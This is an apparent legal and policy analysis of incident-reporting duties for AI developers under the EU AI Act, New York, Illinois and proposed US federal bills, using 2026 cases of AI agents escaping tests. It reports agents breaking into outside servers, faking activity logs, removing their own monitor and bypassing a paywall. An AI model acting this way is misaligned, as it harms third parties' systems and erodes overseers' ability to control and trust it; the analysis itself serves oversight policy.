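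OpenAI's and Anthropic's July 2026 disclosures came in the last weeks before enforcement began, when any EU reporting duty was already law but the Commission could not yet use these powers. For models already on the market in August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC.

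Signatories to the Code also recognise that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with EU data breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says the principle may not hold in practice. The Code's wording does not stop a regulator from using what a company has reported.

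### Does the EU duty cover a model under test?

SB 315 applies to frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, and New York's law does too if the model has the required link to the state. The EU text is much less clear. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the company places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Given these provisions, there is a strong case that Article 55 does not cover an incident during an internal test of an entirely new model that has never been on the market.

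The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. An evaluation that deliberately sends an agent to live websites could qualify. But the exception may not cover an agent that escapes from an environment that was supposed to be sealed, because the company can argue that it never meant to test anything in the real world. Oddly, a developer that lost control of its test would then have a weaker duty to report than one that chose to use the live internet.

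Parts of the Code support extending coverage to unreleased models. Its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. They must also have a safety framework in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, so some of their commitments begin before then. However, the Code does not explicitly extend the reporting deadlines to unreleased models, and its broad statements about a model's life cannot easily override an exclusion in the Act.

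Many tests involve a variant of a model already on sale, such as the same model with its safeguards switched off. The case for reporting incidents in these tests is stronger. The Code groups versions of a model together for systemic risk assessment, expressly including the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A company would therefore struggle to argue that an incident fell outside the duty only because customers were using a safer version. It is also unsettled how much a new model must differ from its predecessor to count as separate.

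The AI Office may still learn about an incident that did not have to be reported. Before releasing a model, signatories must carry out a full assessment of its systemic risks, taking account of serious incidents and near-misses, and report to the AI Office on what they did. That report could include a test incident, but perhaps months after it happened and only as part of a much longer document.

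### One invented case under three regimes

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer that has signed the Code is testing an unreleased model, partly at an office in New York. During a cybersecurity evaluation on 1 March, an agent leaves its test environment and enters a server belonging to an ordinary retailer. It looks at some technical files and runs a few commands. It copies no personal data, damages nothing, hurts nobody and does not try to deceive the developer. Staff discover all this at 9 a.m. on 10 March.

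| Regime | Is a report due? | Who would receive it | Latest date if it were due |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 13 March, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 13 March, 9 a.m. |
| EU, AI Act alone | Almost certainly not | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed date; without undue delay |
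| EU, Code of Practice | Probably not, but arguable | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 March |

New York and Illinois law fairly clearly do not require a report. The developer lost control of its agent, but nobody was injured, the damage was nowhere near catastrophic and there was no deception. The EU Act alone would probably not require one either, even if the model had been on sale, because there was no serious harm. Only the Code is difficult to apply. The intrusion is a cyberattack in the ordinary sense, but the developer could argue that it was not serious, that it caused none of the harms in Article 3 or that the model was unreleased, and would need to win only one of these arguments. A cautious company would still file within five days, because an unnecessary report is much less trouble than a dispute over a missing one.

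Small changes to the facts would change what must be reported. If the agent had falsified its logs to hide the intrusion from the developer, both states' deception clauses would become relevant, and the dispute would be over whether the falsification demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the server had belonged to a hospital and the intrusion had injured one patient, reports would be due in both states within 72 hours. The EU would require a report only if the injury was serious and its reporting duty covered the model.

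Suppose instead that the model had been on sale in Europe and the agent had wiped the retailer's records. If the damage was serious, a signatory would clearly have to report it within 15 days, and probably within five. New York and Illinois would still require no report unless the loss exceeded $1 billion. The three regimes' incident-reporting rules would not require the developer to tell the retailer in any of these versions.

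## What does the US federal government require, and what is proposed?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute generally required developers to tell anyone that their models had behaved dangerously. Since September, the White House had signed a voluntary accord with six companies, demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately, and started to design a reporting process. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would make reporting compulsory. One of them, the FRONTIER Act, would very probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but another, which its sponsors introduced two days after OpenAI acknowledged its role in the break-in, probably would not have.

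Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that lawmakers had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the technology to state laws and general-purpose statutes. Securities and consumer law can sometimes force disclosure, but neither deals specifically with AI agents that leave a test environment. In a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases, Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he introduced a reporting bill in June because the country had "no clear and formal mechanism" for learning that something had gone wrong.

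### What has the White House added?

The administration began with a voluntary approach. In an executive order of 2 June, it told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, according to MeriTalk.

On 29 September President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of those terms by itself commits the companies to report incidents to the government.

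In October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm, according to Hoefer. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

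A White House task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by saying they "must" report incidents. Such a duty requires a statute or an agency rule made under one, and Congress has passed no statute on reporting AI incidents. A developer that ignored the demand would therefore not be fined for failing to report.

But the government can pressure developers in other ways. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models after learning of a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Other developers that saw this have good reason to answer when officials ask about an incident, whether or not the law requires them to.

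Michael's process may not be working yet. On 3 November Hoefer still described parts of the government as "building the machinery" for incident reporting, and it is unclear whether developers have been able to use the process since then. They can, however, share details of incidents and near-misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA through channels set up by the guide that the three agencies published on 16 October.

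### What do the agencies recommend?

The guide is voluntary. It recommends that, in addition to notifying the federal government, a developer should preserve evidence, reconstruct what its agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. The developer should also strengthen its controls before the affected systems resume operation.

Several of these practices address problems that occurred at OpenAI. METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which is much harder if agents cannot write to the logs. OpenAI restarted cybersecurity evaluations two days after responders discovered that agents had taken control of shared software, and agents soon reached the internet again. A proper root-cause analysis in those two days might have connected the takeover with the message board that other staff had already seen. Two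 days is a short time for such an analysis, but the guide advises delaying the restart until the controls are stronger.

Even voluntary practices can gain some legal weight. Hoefer expects the resulting records to help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones. A company that skipped a published precaution would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the result.

### Four proposals for compulsory reporting

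Moran's bill of 25 June is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477. On 23 July Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, with Moran as co-sponsor. The same day, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Anthropic has also sent members of Congress a private draft of its own AI safety bill, which the law firm Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

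| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Attempts to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access; certain dangerous capabilities; some near-misses | Loss of control, interference with shutdown, concealment, or unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage; all outside structured testing | Loss of control; unauthorised access to model weights; catastrophic harm; deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Major safety incidents |
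| Developer's deadline | 7 days | 15 days | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Not public |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security | Commerce Department; law enforcement for imminent risks | Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $2 million a day | $2 million a day | $1 million a day | Not public |
| State reporting laws | No override | No override | Bars "new substantive obligations"; November summary would keep stricter state laws | Overrides some |
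| Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? | Probably | Probably not | Very probably | Unclear |

If the reporting deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, a report would have been due on 23 July under the FRONTIER Act, on 27 July under Moran's bill and, if Lieu's bill had applied, on 4 August under that bill. OpenAI went public before all three dates, so the bills could have made more difference by requiring a report on the earlier warning signs.

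### Moran's bill and the warnings in May

Moran's bill has the widest trigger. It covers behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade human oversight, deceive its operators, get around safeguards or obtain unauthorised access to systems, even if no one is harmed. The seven days start when the developer knows, or reasonably believes, that such behaviour has occurred.

The bill has a narrow exception for evaluations. The evaluation alone must have elicited the behaviour, and it must have been designed to do so. The model must also not be in production use, and the behaviour must not indicate how the model would act in such use. OpenAI could say that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, but it would have more trouble showing that the test alone caused an attack on an outside company, or that the attack revealed nothing about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

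The exception would have helped OpenAI even less in May. The problem began in training, and by the end of May an internal team had seen cases of forbidden internet access. If the bill had been in force and covered the models, OpenAI would have had to report by early June, more than a month before the break-in. The report might not have prevented anything, since Commerce would have had to recognise its importance and contact OpenAI, but somebody outside the team that first saw the problem would have known about it.

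The bill is broad enough that a developer could be filing reports constantly, and the few that mattered might get lost. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, often kept looking for ways around restrictions, and the bill sets no minimum severity for reporting that kind of behaviour. Commerce would have to write guidelines and, "to the maximum extent practicable", keep its rules from imposing an undue burden. It would also decide which models the law covers.

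The bill also covers near-misses, but only those in which luck or an outsider prevented serious harm. A developer would not have to report a near-miss if its own safeguards prevented the harm. The three agencies' definition of a near-miss has no such limit. An outsider's safeguard, the police spam filter, stopped the false murder tip, but one false tip probably would not have posed a serious enough risk to public safety to require a report under the bill.

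### Why would the Kill Switch Act miss the break-in?

A bill from Rep. Ted Lieu would require companies to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. His office said the bill's reporting rules were there "so we actually learn from failures". The bill counts an event as a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It therefore might not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out while taking a structured test.

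The bill probably would not have required a report of the break-in. Its exclusion covers not only red-teaming but also "other structured testing", which the bill does not define and which need not take place in a controlled environment. Fox News concluded that the break-in would probably not have triggered the bill's shutdown power, which depends on the same definition. The bill could still be read to cover the break-in, because it defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. "Outside" could also be read literally, since Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test.

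Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to another obstacle: the bill covers systems offered to third parties, but one of the models in the break-in was unreleased. The bill also applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that means each model separately, every new model would be exempt at first because it had no revenue the year before. A more sensible reading is a company's total revenue from all its covered models. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days, so it could clarify how revenue is counted, but the exclusion for testing is in a different definition.

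The bill appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement but does not cover the incident because its text was drafted earlier. The published version is stamped as drafted on 13 July, the last day of the break-in and three days before Hugging Face announced it. The sponsors could not have written the exclusion with this case in mind, but they did not remove it before introducing the bill.

The exclusion makes sense for a model that resists shutdown in a sealed test, since researchers run such tests to find that behaviour, but much less sense when the test affects someone who never agreed to take part. Adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a model reaches an outside system would fix most of the problem.

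The bill more clearly covers a much less harmful incident, the October case in which an OpenAI coding agent removed its own monitor. That agent was doing ordinary work, and the bill expressly covers subverting a monitoring mechanism. If the bill's revenue test applied to the company as a whole, OpenAI would have had to report the monitor's removal but probably not the attack on Hugging Face.

### What does the FRONTIER Act change?

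The FRONTIER Act uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the requirement of death or injury from two of them. Loss of control of a frontier model would be reportable whatever its consequences, with no exception for evaluations. Only the clause on deception keeps that exception.

At Hugging Face, agents carried out an attack that OpenAI had not asked for and did not know about, which is a loss of control in any ordinary sense. The bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could argue that it never lost the ability to switch the agents off. But that ability was of little use while OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing. The bill's section on state law refers separately to loss of control over a "deployed model", which suggests that the broader wording in the definition was meant to include models still being tested.

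The lack of a definition of loss of control is a bigger problem for minor incidents. An agent that files 20 visa forms on the wrong website has escaped its operator's control in one sense, but Congress may not want a report within 72 hours every time an agent strays from its task. The federal agencies' definition of a control incident would be an obvious starting point, though it also does not specify how significant an action must be. The bill lets the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security make rules on a list of subjects, but the list does not include defining loss of control.

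As in Illinois, the 72 hours start when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. OpenAI arguably had such facts on 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken over the shared software. If so, a report would have been due on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face.

Penalties would be heavier than under state law. The $1 million maximum would apply to each day of a violation, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million. The penalties would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to face penalties in California, New York or Illinois. State attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and could sue over missing ones.

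The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, internal use or release if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Each order would have to state the criteria for lifting it. OpenAI gave no measurable criteria when it paused its own training in August. An incident like the Hugging Face one might not justify an order, because the bill sets the same threshold for a catastrophe as California does, and the risk would have to be present or impending.

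None of the three House bills requires anyone to notify the party affected by an incident. They also keep developers' reports confidential. Under these bills, Hugging Face would still have depended on OpenAI choosing to contact it.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks. The firm's summary gives no reporting deadline for developers. The draft's definition of a major incident would determine whether it covered the break-in, but Anthropic has shared the text only privately.

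The draft would let only the Commerce Department seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. Anthropic has an interest in this, since Commerce cut off access to its models in June without going to court. The FRONTIER Act would similarly make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. Both proposals would add reporting duties but limit the informal power that gives the White House's current demands some force.

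### A ceiling on state law

The bills' sponsors broadly agree that developers should report serious incidents. They disagree much more about whether states should be allowed to require more than Congress does, which a federal floor would permit and a federal ceiling would prevent.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including incident reporting. The bill does not define "new". If the word means only duties created after the bill becomes law, the reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois might survive. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) suggests they would not, because it describes the clause as aimed at closely related state laws and gives those three laws as examples. However, a court would start with the bill's wording,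 and a sponsor's summary might not settle the matter.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that rules should be consistent across states. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said the bill would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called for one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states at a Washington event on 1 December. He warned that different definitions would burden smaller firms most, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, has argued that 50 different state laws could make the United States fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

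These arguments are weaker for incident reporting than for AI regulation in general. Only three states are known to impose such reporting duties, their definitions are nearly identical, and they apply to developers that train the most capable models, so few small businesses will file a report. The trade group's economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but this estimate does not measure what incident reports cost. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out.

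A better argument for national rules is that an agent can train in one state and break into a server in another. New York's law depends partly on where a model is developed or operating, which would not matter under a federal duty. One federal office could also compare incidents across companies without assembling reports from several states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a broad override but told the December event that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

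### A federal floor

Fiefia mainly objects that states have acted where Congress has not. He criticised a three-year ban on state laws and called three years "a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June and that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act's clause has no end date, so his objection applies to it more strongly.

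Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that states had served as a backstop while Congress stalled. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the June draft was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that the draft would do more harm than good as written because it would override state laws.

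California's administration has recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, the state probably could not adopt either, because of the act's ceiling on state requirements. If the federal definition then turned out to have a gap, as SB 53's did in July, only Congress could fill it.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that would no longer override state laws more protective than the federal one, only weaker ones. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the bill would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes.

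A floor is better for incident reporting, because an additional state report is a small burden for a large developer and a missing report can harm others. But someone would have to decide which laws are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this question. A state law might have a shorter deadline than the federal one but cover fewer incidents. Congress could avoid much of the dispute by comparing each duty separately and by letting one report meet both federal and state requirements. New York and Illinois already allow a single report if they accept a federal rule as equivalent.

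### The case for voluntary reporting

The White House's legislative framework of 20 March preferred industry-led standards and opposed a new federal body with broad power to make rules for AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). A bill before the House, the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, describes a NIST programme for collecting voluntary reports of AI flaws and failures, with common definitions and a national database.

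There is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary reports. Officials published their first definition of a control incident only in October, and a few years of voluntary reports could show which events companies should be legally required to report. Companies may also describe a failure more candidly if nobody can fine them for how they classify it. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the government even though no federal law required it to.

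But a voluntary system works worst for the incidents a company most wants to hide. If California is right that OpenAI did not publicly report most of its losses of control, a database of voluntary disclosures would have omitted them, and officials could not have known how many were missing. Voluntary reporting is useful for near-misses and minor flaws, where a legal duty might produce more paperwork than information, but it is a poor substitute for a duty to report a break-in at another company.

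### What could the next Congress pass?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Lieu wants a vote on the Kill Switch Act before then. In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a FRONTIER Act hearing in November and that a combined AI bill might reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, so that timetable looks very optimistic.

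Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would also set a federal floor. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will be in the House. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed prompt reporting of material incidents, including loss of control over agents and failures of critical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

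Democrats could not pass a law with these majorities alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. They are also well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The March framework asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens". A Democratic bill that set only a minimum standard for states would give the White House new federal rules without removing the state laws it objects to. Some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

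A federal incident-reporting requirement has a better chance of passing than most of the agenda. The administration has already said that developers must disclose incidents, so it would struggle to oppose a legal duty on principle. Moran, the Republican behind the June bill, co-chairs a new cross-party AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members. A separate reporting bill like his could leave state laws in place and avoid the dispute that has divided Obernolte and Trahan, but companies seeking a single national standard would gain little from it.

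Even a quick agreement would not produce reports immediately. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce up to 180 days to set up its reporting system, and Moran's bill would give it the same amount of time to decide which models are covered.

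## Which general laws can force or punish disclosure?

AI developers are also subject to laws that apply to any business. These laws mostly require disclosure to investors or to people whose personal data has leaked, and they punish companies that mislead the public or cause harm. Few would make a developer announce that its agents had broken into someone else's computers. In 2026, the clearest duty under these laws to describe agent incidents came from Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public.

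| Law | Trigger | Did a 2026 agent incident meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| SEC incident rule | A listed company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Not at OpenAI or Anthropic in the summer, since neither was listed |
| Share-offering rules | A company offers shares to the public | Yes, for Anthropic in October |
| State breach-notification laws | Exposure of certain kinds of personal information | Possibly in one Anthropic case |
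| Federal Trade Commission Act | A misleading claim that matters to consumers | Arguable |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation | Access yes, human intent doubtful |
| Negligence | Carelessness that causes a loss the law compensates | Carelessness arguable, but the type of loss is an obstacle |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Alleged in two suits over Hugging Face |

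### Would the SEC's four-day rule cover an agent's break-in?

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Merken and Scarcella explain that the company must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The company can't postpone the deadline indefinitely by avoiding a decision, because the rule also requires it to assess materiality without unreasonable delay.

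Even for a listed developer, the rule fits agent incidents poorly. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorised occurrence on, or conducted through, a company's information systems that endangers those systems or the information on them. An attack launched from a developer's computers is "conducted through" its systems, but it doesn't count if it endangers only somebody else's. The rule therefore probably wouldn't have covered the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. The definition includes systems that a company uses without owning, such as rented cloud servers, but it would be hard to argue that a company "uses" a server its agent has broken into.

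The Hugging Face case is different because agents had also taken administrator-level control of software inside OpenAI. The SEC treats a series of related occurrences as one incident, so if OpenAI had been publicly listed, it would have had to consider whether the whole episode was material, and could not have dismissed it just because the direct damage was small. NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning* reports that Anthropic has warned investors that troubling model behaviour could bring lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm".

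### What did Anthropic have to tell investors?

Before a company first sells shares to the US public, it normally files a registration statement on Form S-1, which must describe the material risks to its business. If the statement contains a material falsehood or omission, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. The company therefore has a strong reason to mention anything that might later look important.

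Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on 1 June, before any of the summer's incidents became public, and published the filing on 26 October. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Almazora's *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (2026) reports that Reuters found the risk section longer than in a confidential version it had seen. The agent incidents may explain some of the growth, but a company can add risks for many other reasons.

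The filing says four models left their test environments and reached real systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model was working on a task it could not complete. It used a password it came across to gain administrator rights on an outside organisation's system, where it collected more credentials, altered settings and saw one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another. Anthropic had published three such cases in July and a fourth by September, so at most some of the details were new, although Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed.

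Investors also learned that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next base model for more than a month while it strengthened protections against theft of its models. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. The company warned that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

Anthropic had to describe real events as well as hypothetical ones. In a 2021 case about a security flaw at Google, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting something as merely a risk when it has already happened. Warning only that agents "could" enter other people's systems would have been risky, since Anthropic knew that they had.

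The prospectus discloses that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic a compulsory demand for information in October. It lists negligence, product liability, consumer protection and failure to warn as possible grounds for claims. It also says it is unsettled whether an AI system is a product or a service, which matters because product liability can apply even when a company was careful. Anthropic also doubts that the liability limits in its contracts would be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over what agents do, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Those limits would be even less useful against an organisation like Hugging Face, which never agreed to them as a customer.

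OpenAI was also preparing to go public in August. It is unclear whether OpenAI has submitted a registration statement, because a company can start with a confidential draft, as Anthropic did, and doesn't have to publish its filing until 15 days before it begins marketing the shares.

### Does a break-in count as a data breach?

The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the Hugging Face break-in as a "massive artificial intelligence data breach", but whether a breach-notification law applied depends on what data was involved. These laws differ by state, but they generally cover a person's name combined with sensitive information, such as a Social Security or bank account number. Many also cover login details for online accounts.

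In July, Hugging Face was still assessing whether the agents had reached customer data, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later described the five customer datasets that the agents opened, and nothing in its account suggests that they held the kinds of personal information that would require notification. The Anthropic case in which a model viewed someone's personal data comes closer to requiring it, but that would depend on what the data was and where the person lived. Some states require notification only if an intruder acquired the data, so viewing it might not be enough.

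These laws place the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. If an agent reads a company's customer records, that company has to notify its customers, and the developer responsible for the agent generally does not. But an organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing. In such cases, the people whose data was at risk would depend on the developer choosing to tell the organisation.

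### When is a safety claim deceptive?

The FTC can act against a business whose claims or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the business meant to deceive. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC could use this power against a company that conceals known security weaknesses or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

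Silence about an incident is harder to punish, because a developer that has promised nothing about its testing has made no claim to consumers that the incident contradicts. But a developer misleads consumers if it advertises strict containment while knowing that its agents keep escaping. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises rather than specific ones.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI told the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News. If he is right, the FTC would have a reasonable case that these assurances were misleading. OpenAI could answer that people choose ChatGPT for what it does, so a claim about internal tests did not affect their decisions. That argument is weaker for business customers, who give agents access to their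 own systems and have good reason to care whether OpenAI can control those agents.

The FTC's current probe of Anthropic and OpenAI covers security failures and marketing materials, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. Even if the commission proves deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deceptive practices. It can order the company to stop, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order.

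States have similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). That case, however, concerns harm to ChatGPT's users and began before the agent incidents became public.

### Who intended to break in?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US federal law against hacking. Its most relevant offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without authorisation and took code and credentials. If a person at OpenAI had typed the same commands, it would be hard to dispute that they had committed this offence.

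But nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered the intrusion. Companies can be criminally liable for what their employees do at work, and a prosecutor could try to extend that liability to what an AI agent does. That theory is untested, and a court would first have to accept that software can have intent in the legal sense. Otherwise, the prosecutor would have to show that a person had the intent. Merken and Scarcella say the Justice Department could argue that a company knowingly or recklessly allowed its system's misconduct. Recklessness alone would not be enough here, because the Act punishes reckless damage only where the access was intentional.

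Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge when someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The evidence against OpenAI is strongest for the two weeks before the break-in, when it resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days after finding that agents had taken over shared software. But staff had also investigated the alerts, taken the software offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, which looks more like a poor response than deliberate avoidance.

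Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A lack of malice would not by itself be a defence, because the test under the Act is whether someone meant to enter, so it also covers a hacker who breaks in out of curiosity.

Other incidents might not count as unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. Anyone could edit the German wiki or submit a tip to the Philadelphia police, so those gates were up. A case that Anthropic disclosed on 25 October is less clear. Without a person's authorisation, Claude got around a paywall to collect voter totals for Georgia. The totals were public information, but the paywall looks like a gate that was down.

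The Act also lets victims sue, for instance if they lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion. They would still have to prove intent. Victims cannot sue under the Act for negligent software design, and OpenAI would probably argue that the case is about exactly that.

### Could an affected company sue for negligence?

A claimant suing for negligence doesn't have to prove intent, but must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a loss that the law compensates. The failure to take reasonable care may be the easiest part to prove. OpenAI ran its hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and restarted evaluations soon after a serious warning. Anthropic and its testing partner left an environment connected to the internet when it was supposed to be offline.

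The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. In 2019, the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost income because of a large gas leak nearby. Hugging Face had to investigate, replace credentials and repair its systems, but nobody was hurt, and the servers may not have been physically damaged. It has a better argument than those businesses did, because the agents entered its own systems, but it would have to persuade a court that tampering with a computer counts as property damage.

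Under a Californian law, AB 316, a developer can no longer escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm on its own, as *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) explains. It can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else, such as Anthropic's testing partner in a case against Anthropic, might be partly at fault. AB 316 also does not remove the need to prove the knowledge or intent that a hacking law requires.

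### Who has sued over Hugging Face?

On 29 September, a New York non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC believed this was the first public attempt to make an AI developer answer in court for damage done by its own rogue agents. Hugging Face has not joined the suit. LASST is not seeking damages, only an order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, or causing such access, and from certain unsafe development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

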